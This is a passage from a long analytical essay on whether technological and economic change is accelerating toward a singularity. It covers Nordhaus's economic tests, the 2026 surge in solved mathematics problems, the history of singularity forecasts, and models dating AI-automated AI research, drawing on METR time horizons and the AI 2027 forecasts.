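In Nordhaus's model, growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it replaces them easily, businesses use more and more information, the fastest-improving input, and growth rises without limit. If it doesn't, the scarce inputs hold back the whole economy, however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus gives the example of food, which an iPhone's output can't replace.

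He derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What should happen near a singularity | Result | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | |
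| Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Productivity rises outside the computer industry in ways that official figures miss | Negative | |

In his final test, Nordhaus found no broad rise in measured productivity outside computing. This result counters a common defence of accelerating change, that official statistics miss it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that statisticians had no good way to measure. Nordhaus agreed that official figures underestimated progress in products such as mobile phones, but if computing were transforming other industries, their measured productivity should have risen too.

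The estimates of 100 years or more are much weaker evidence. Nordhaus projected that capital's share of income would keep rising at its recent rate, about half a percentage point a year, until it reached 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model. He called this a primitive exercise. A straight line is a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate, because the process would look slow at first. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on a model with much stronger assumptions about technological change than Roodman's fit to world output, but still thought the tests counted against a singularity in the near future.

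Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before the current wave of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates his tests. The lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, kept three of the six tests and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output partly because it expects the ratio to fall in an automated economy, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise.

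The lab calculates how much each indicator would normally vary if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A recent value in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one in the top 5% counts as strong evidence. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
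| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour; growth in total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital along its supply chain |

Six of the twelve indicators are in the top two categories, whereas chance alone would put two or three there if nothing had changed since 2010. However, several of them measure related things. The two strong ratings are also weaker evidence of acceleration than they sound, because both indicators are continuing an upward trend that began long ago. The lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence by comparing each indicator with 2010, so an indicator can be rated strong without speeding up.

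In July, five months after Brynjolfsson announced the takeoff, the lab rated all three measures of growth neutral, including output per hour. It found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". These ratings don't rule out that a transformation has begun, because they predate the autumn results and a new technology can take years to affect output.

Investment in AI has sped up. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter report that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the companies expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The spending shows how much the companies are betting on faster growth, but it won't be evidence that growth has sped up until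 the returns arrive.

### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence for acceleration comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent pace, equivalent to 64 a year, is at least 68 times the average for those 34 years. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from mathematicians who relied heavily on it.

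A different ranking supports the finding. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the papers OpenAI released in October covered 90 of the 500 open problems that the website ProofAtlas ranks as most important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) says that language models produced the ranking by comparing pairs of problems, and that it doesn't represent an expert consensus. The two lists measure importance differently, so the way one of them chose its problems is unlikely to explain the surge.

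djbinder found no sign that AI had mainly solved problems that happened to suit it, particularly those that a single counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November also makes such selection less likely, since people had named that problem in advance as a test.

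However, AI fails more often than the list of successes suggests. OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given, or 9%, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The company has not published data on the problems they failed to solve. But the agents used only about three hours of computing per solution, so a low success rate can still produce hundreds of results in a few weeks.

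A count of solved problems also measures only part of mathematical progress. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) sees the start of a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs", but he also imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better at the subject than people. He presents this as an outcome to avoid, not a prediction.

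The pace can't continue for long on a fixed list, either. Only 68 of the top 100 problems remain, and at 64 a year they would all be solved in about 13 months. Part of the surge may therefore come from clearing a backlog that had built up over decades. After that, the speed of progress in mathematics will depend on how quickly people and AI systems find new questions worth answering.

### Fast fields and a steady economy

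A field can speed up greatly without adding much to total output if it is a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and increases its output by 50% in a year adds half a percentage point to growth. Research in pure mathematics makes up far less than 1% of the economy, and most of its results have no immediate commercial use.

Fast-growing industries also tend to become a smaller share of the economy. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. When something became cheaper relative to other goods, people generally bought more of it, but not enough to maintain its share of their spending. Overall growth then depends increasingly on industries that improve slowly, such as in-person services.

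AI can also speed up parts of a single job far more than the whole job. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI has made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. They still have to think of theorems, write up the results and understand them. If AI cut the time for a third of someone's work to almost nothing and left the rest unchanged, that person would finish everything about 1.5 times as fast, and a faster AI would hardly help.

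Growth might accelerate even if research productivity keeps falling and each new idea is harder to find than the last. For decades, companies and governments kept growth steady by paying for more and more researchers. AI systems that can do the work of researchers could expand this workforce much faster than population growth or education can. The results in mathematics suggest that AI has begun to do such work in one field where a computer can check the answers.

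Technology and the economy change faster now than in the distant past, so the weak version of accelerating change is true. Output per person barely grew for most of history, but in the United States it has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1870. That rate has not kept rising, although a law of steady acceleration would require it to.

The evidence is against the strong version of the claim, that progress is smooth enough to predict dates from. The US economy has grown fairly smoothly, but its growth is close to an ordinary exponential, which doesn't single out any year. Mathematics did accelerate, but so abruptly that people who followed it closely got the timing wrong. Noahpinion recalls in *AI biosecurity* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment that thezvi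 quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky noted that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

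## Why some advocates gave up the claim of steady acceleration

Between 2001 and 2014, long before the events of 2026, several people who expected a singularity stopped relying on smooth acceleration. They gave up the hardware curves, and some also dropped the word "singularity", but they kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. They had decided that a curve of computing prices couldn't show when a machine would become intelligent, or how fast progress would be afterwards. Few of them gave up the curves because computing had slowed down, and most still thought it was getting cheaper on schedule.

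### Moore's law with faster engineers

In 1996, Yudkowsky himself used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010). Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, so once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and the whole series would be over in four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

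Yudkowsky still thought that research would change pace once machines did it, and in 2001 he put this to Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which a single trend took a $1,000 computer from matching one human brain to matching a thousand, then a billion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking whether a trend set by human engineers would still hold once such machines existed. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became smarter.

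Yudkowsky thought there was no reason to expect such a match. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months and then start running on the computers they design, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the whole series ends after 36 months. He didn't take that figure literally, but he thought progress should be faster than the old trend.

For the old pace to continue, each doubling would have to take twice as much work as the one before. The chip data that Bloom and colleagues collected suggest that each takes only about 14% more, which would lengthen the whole series of doublings from 36 months to about 42. The actual process would take longer, since engineers also wait for factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the engineers think faster.

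Yudkowsky also considered a defence that Kurzweil had not made, that people have decades of data on Moore's law and none on superintelligence. He replied that, in an extreme case, minds running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

This objection applies to the period from 2029 to 2045, when Kurzweil expects machines to match people and then far outnumber them while computing improves at roughly its old pace. It doesn't affect his date of 2029, because people do most of the research until then. In 2007 Yudkowsky generalized the objection, arguing against extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

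An intelligence explosion also needs no acceleration beforehand. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 by pulling a control rod in stages out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each of the earlier pulls, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

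Fermi knew roughly when the change would come because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence that well, and gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people probably can't know.

### Hardware without software

Vinge based his 1993 range of dates largely on hardware, but in a 2003 reprint he acknowledged that sufficiently powerful computers might arrive before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent. In a talk to computing specialists, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios. In that scenario, hardware keeps improving exponentially for long enough to produce "our post-human successors".

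In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop buying faster chips because nobody can use them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit. In this scenario, the singularity still hasn't arrived by 2040, and elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking what happened to it.

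Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely future that wasn't a catastrophe, and expected it to be possible "in the fairly near future". But he no longer assumed that the hardware trend would continue by itself and bring intelligence with it. His alternative now looks unlikely, since AI companies have found uses for about as much computing power as they can buy. He was right, though, that the hardware trend depended on software, because demand for AI now pays for much of the new hardware.

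Chalmers took the same objection further and restated the argument without relying on a growth curve. In his version, AI will reach the human level, soon surpass the most intelligent person, and soon after that be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He wrote that hardware extrapolation was "not a good guide" because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil's dates relied on reproducing the brain, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found them too optimistic.

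Chalmers therefore allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He kept the feedback loop, which in his account depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent successor. He also described how the loop could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

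In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon stated that their argument did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends were exponential. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work. They still used hardware trends for one limited purpose, forecasting when people could copy a human brain into a computer. The brain already contains the "software" for this, so much of the remaining work might be engineering.

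### A new name, and a book that avoids the word

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for the change, not a doctrinal one. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, and agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. It added that the new name suited its move toward technical research, and that its mission was the same as before.

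Some supporters were glad to drop "Singularity" from the institute's name. One wrote in the discussion under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers odd associations. The organisation tied to Kurzweil, whose argument still relied on exponential curves, kept the word.

Bostrom deliberately broke with the transhumanist expectation that accelerating technology would lead to the singularity, although The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his ideas to that movement. He states on the first page of chapter 1 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the book is not about "technological acceleration" or "exponential growth". He dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia.

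He still described Hanson's growth modes but put little weight on them, writing that the case for a revolution in machine intelligence "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion and thought AI might pass the human level without slowing down.

Bostrom had dropped the claim that progress accelerates steadily up to human-level AI, but he still relied on accelerating growth after that point. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad notes that in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. For example, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s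 and fewer than one in the 2000s.

This is a serious objection to Chalmers and Bostrom, because neither had measured how quickly AI research gets harder. It isn't decisive, because AI could also multiply the number of researchers, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites evidence that the gains could outweigh the difficulty.

### Peter Thiel and the stagnation of everything else

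Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the Singularity Institute's main funders while arguing that technology had stagnated. In *The End of the Future*, a 2011 essay for *National Review*, he wrote that people were no longer travelling faster, citing the 2003 retirement of the supersonic airliner Concorde. He was also disappointed by progress in energy and medicine, but saw computing as the great exception.

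These views conflict only if the singularity is supposed to come from accelerating change. On that theory, AI will arrive because technology as a whole keeps speeding up, so forty years of slow progress in most fields would be evidence against the theory. An intelligence explosion requires progress only in AI until machines can improve themselves, so it could happen even if aircraft, power stations and medicines did not improve in the meantime.

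Yudkowsky held a similar combination of views. He found it "extremely questionable" that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though scientists were publishing far more papers. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's figures, in which annual growth in US total-factor productivity (how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital) fell from 0.75% before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards.

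Stagnation also casts some doubt on the intelligence explosion, though. If other fields slowed down because ideas became harder to find, AI research might slow down for the same reason, which is Thorstad's objection. Thiel's position is consistent, but it needs a reason to think AI will escape whatever held back the other fields.

### How the forecasts widened

Advocates who gave up the claim of steady acceleration could no longer use it to predict a date. In May 2013, Muehlhauser examined what could still be said about timing in a post for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?* He found no trend in software as reliable as Moore's law, and listed events that could speed up or delay AI, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience or the collapse of society. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100.

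| Who | Year made | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trends |
| Yudkowsky, in Chalmers | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Hardware trends |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI probably before 2100, but surprising before 2040 | Judgement |
| Muehlhauser, for MIRI | 2013 | A chance below 70% by 2043 and above 30% by 2113 | Judgement |

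Muehlhauser's rule excludes very little. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2043 can satisfy it, as can someone who gives it 65%. It does exclude the view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who told Yudkowsky in 2009 that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable than a few decades. The wide range accurately reflected how little anyone knew, but it hardly helped governments or donors decide how urgent the problem was.

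Muehlhauser also gave an example of a trend line doing better than judgement. In 1989 the researcher David Levy asked 43 participants in a computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one named the right year, 1997, and 28 named later years. Kurzweil extended the trend in chess ratings and came very close. Muehlhauser therefore suggested looking for a similar measure for AI in general. It would have to improve predictably, and a given score on it would have to mean that human-level AI had arrived.

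### Kurzweil keeps the curve

Kurzweil never gave up the claim of steady acceleration. In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for the following decade in a post titled *Disappointment in the Future*, and remarked that "right now it's not looking good". Kurzweil later reviewed his own record in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and answered such doubts by pointing to his graphs. He called the exponential curves perhaps his most important predictions and said they had stayed on course.

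He defended a narrower claim there than a general speeding-up of change, namely that basic measures of information technology follow predictable exponential paths. That claim is compatible with stagnation in transport or energy, and with his admission in 2024 that measured productivity growth had slowed. But he did not narrow his larger conclusion. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treats the law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

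The advocates who gave up the claim of steady acceleration had the better argument about method, but Kurzweil's date may still prove more accurate. If human-level AI arrives by 2029 or soon after, he will have been closer than Chalmers, who said in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Forecasters returned to trend lines once researchers could measure what AI systems do, not only the hardware they run on. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to complete it at a stated success rate. In 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The trend is close to the predictable measure Muehlhauser wanted, but it meets his other condition less well because forecasters still have to judge what task length counts as human-level AI.

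### The argument over which school was right

The retrospective forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* judges the accelerating change and event horizon schools the most accurate and calls the intelligence explosion school "interestingly wrong". Its author argues that AI improved fairly continuously as companies spent more on computing power. Larger models sometimes gained an ability suddenly, but each jump made only one more kind of task possible and did not set off further jumps.

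The author also argued from physics. Ordinary computers must use a minimum amount of energy for each irreversible operation, known as Landauer's limit. The author thought that personal computers could exceed the brain's performance by only about a factor of ten before reaching this limit. An AI would then have to build power supplies to grow, which takes years. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy per operation, which would leave far more room for improvement. A commenter added that even if the limit slowed an AI's growth from hours to a week, it would still be an explosion by any historical standard.

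Other commenters objected that an AI might design a more efficient successor, so the rate at which current methods improve sets no firm limit. One commenter thought it was too early to declare any school right, because no singularity had happened.

That last objection is still a strong one against the verdict on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's reactor example would lead one to expect gradual progress while people do most of the research, so such progress is little evidence of what happens when they no longer do. Another commenter said the threshold to watch is the point at which AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself, which AI had not reached by late 2026.

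The post is more convincing about computing power, which mattered as much as Kurzweil and Moravec had said. But it credits accelerating change only with being right about gradual growth. It leaves the school's strong claim untested because it doesn't check any dates.

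## Dates worked out from AI that does AI research

Forecasters who start from measures of AI ability usually extend the trend to the point at which AI could take over AI research, then model how much faster progress would be after that. This method combines a trend line like Kurzweil's with a feedback loop like Good's, and it usually gives dates only a few years away.

### The length of the tasks AI can do

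Many of these forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI model would succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has results for models going back to 2019.

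A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would, but it may still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models from early 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon of Mythos Preview was only about 4 hours for 80% success.

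In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the figure for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast that extends the trend from a horizon of 16 hours to a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, needs seven doublings. Those take 38 months at 165 days each and 30 months at 131.

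The best models were also becoming too capable for the test to measure, because they failed few tasks even in the larger set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This weakness matters a lot for a forecast about AI research, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth an experiment.

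A model's horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's figure for programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and a third to half as long as METR's figure for typical tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about eight weeks of work on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the typical company tasks.

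Naam finds a much larger gap. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Redwood's estimate is for 50% success, which may explain part of the difference between it and Naam's. Real assignments often fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, which can keep success below 80% even on short tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

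If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay a forecast by a little under two years, the time needed for five more doublings at 131 days each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If he is right, the forecasts overestimate how fast task length grows, and the delay will keep getting longer.

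### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. To date the first step, the forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder". They then estimated how much such coders would speed up the research that leads to superintelligence.

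The result depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. One argument for the second pattern is that someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a ten-year one. An infinite horizon would only mean that AI could complete any task a person could, however long.

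But on such a curve, the date of infinity depends on how long the next doubling takes, not on today's horizon. If the next doubling takes four months for both, an AI that can do one-minute tasks reaches an infinite horizon in the same month as one that can do 16-hour tasks. A detailed critique in 2025 challenged the forecasting model's equations, and Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timing, accepted some of its points and promised to change the write-up.

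Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they thought possible.

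In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. "Uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the work of programmers and researchers, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on uplift, so the low uplift figure matters more. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate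 of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

### The successor model and its revisions

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its original calculation with the AI Futures Model. The model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Like the original calculation, the model at first relied on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, which extend the trends in uplift and in AI companies' revenue.

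They also published a simple version of the uplift method, which uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

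The starting speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey. With a doubling time of five months, a starting speed-up of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a starting speed-up of 4 gives September 2027.

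All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found "somewhat encouraging". But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged they might have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

| When | Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
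| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

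AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* announced the April change. In eight months, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved about two years earlier. The medians don't show how unsure some of the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland used the same model, but his dates for those chances were June 2027 and October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

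METR's November report on Anthropic caused the largest change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They now dated a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

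| What the forecasters extended | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that employees reported | Mid-2028 |

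These methods are less independent than they look in the table, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. To get the February date, the forecasters also kept only the runs that produced a result to which their model had given a very low probability. If that probability was low because the model was flawed, the remaining runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters wrote that they had published quickly and had reached no strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

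thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. METR's Thomas Kwa had simplified the AI Futures Model to eight parameters in February, and METR gives the result as 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The November data would probably bring that date forward too, but the gap shows how much depends on details that nobody has measured.

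### What happens once AI does the research

Suppose AI has taken over AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software relative to its level on the day that happened, so A starts at 1, and let g be its growth rate on that day. A simple model of the feedback is dA/dt = gA^(1+f). This is the law that von Foerster's group applied to population, with f in place of k.

As with population, growth is exponential if f is zero and reaches infinity if f is positive. Here that takes 1/(f × g) years. If f is negative, growth slows down.

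This table assumes that g is 1 per year, which means that the software starts out improving about 2.7-fold a year.

| f | A after 2.5 years | A after 5 years | Runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | Infinite | After 5 years |
| 0.02 | 13 | 194 | After 50 years |
| 0 | 12 | 148 | Never |
| −0.2 | 8 | 32 | Never |

Small differences in f move the date by decades. They are also hard to detect, because after two and a half years the software is only about 7% better with an f of 0.02 than with an f of zero. Even with an f of zero, which produces no runaway, software becomes 148 times as efficient in five years.

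Two effects determine f. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which raises f. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work, which lowers f. Suppose doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research done per year. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and f is about 0.42. If it takes twice as much work, the effects cancel and f is zero. If it takes 2.5 times as much, f is about −0.32.

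An explosion can therefore still happen as ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This suggests a lower f, but not necessarily one below zero. Forethought's 2025 paper cites evidence that f could be positive. Both the analysis and the paper rely on evidence from a period when people did the research and companies kept increasing their budgets, so neither has measured f for AI systems working alone on a fixed supply of chips.

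The need for experiments could change the answer, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give a company more chips. Suppose that research output depends equally on the number of researchers and on the computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises output only 1.4-fold. If the next doubling of efficiency still takes 1.5 times as much work, f falls from 0.42 to about −0.08, and no explosion occurs.

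Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would restore some of the lost speed. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full size still takes a lot of computing power. Some steps may not speed up at all. If a fifth of research time today is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, progress can never become more than five times as fast, however good the AI researchers are. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

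### What the companies have measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI can already do. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

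If the odds of success on the shorter tasks kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete 90% of them by about February 2028. That is close to OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it repeated in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). But the calculation rests on two measurements, and an agent that reliably finishes half-day tasks would still need someone to assign them.

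The rise may also exaggerate how much the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well, though the rise would understate the improvement if they began assigning harder tasks. In OpenAI's September figures, an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded. The figures also show that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks since early in the year.

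The success rate also leaves out the choice of what to research. The researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. OpenAI's target for 2028 is a system that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet it while people still choose what to research.

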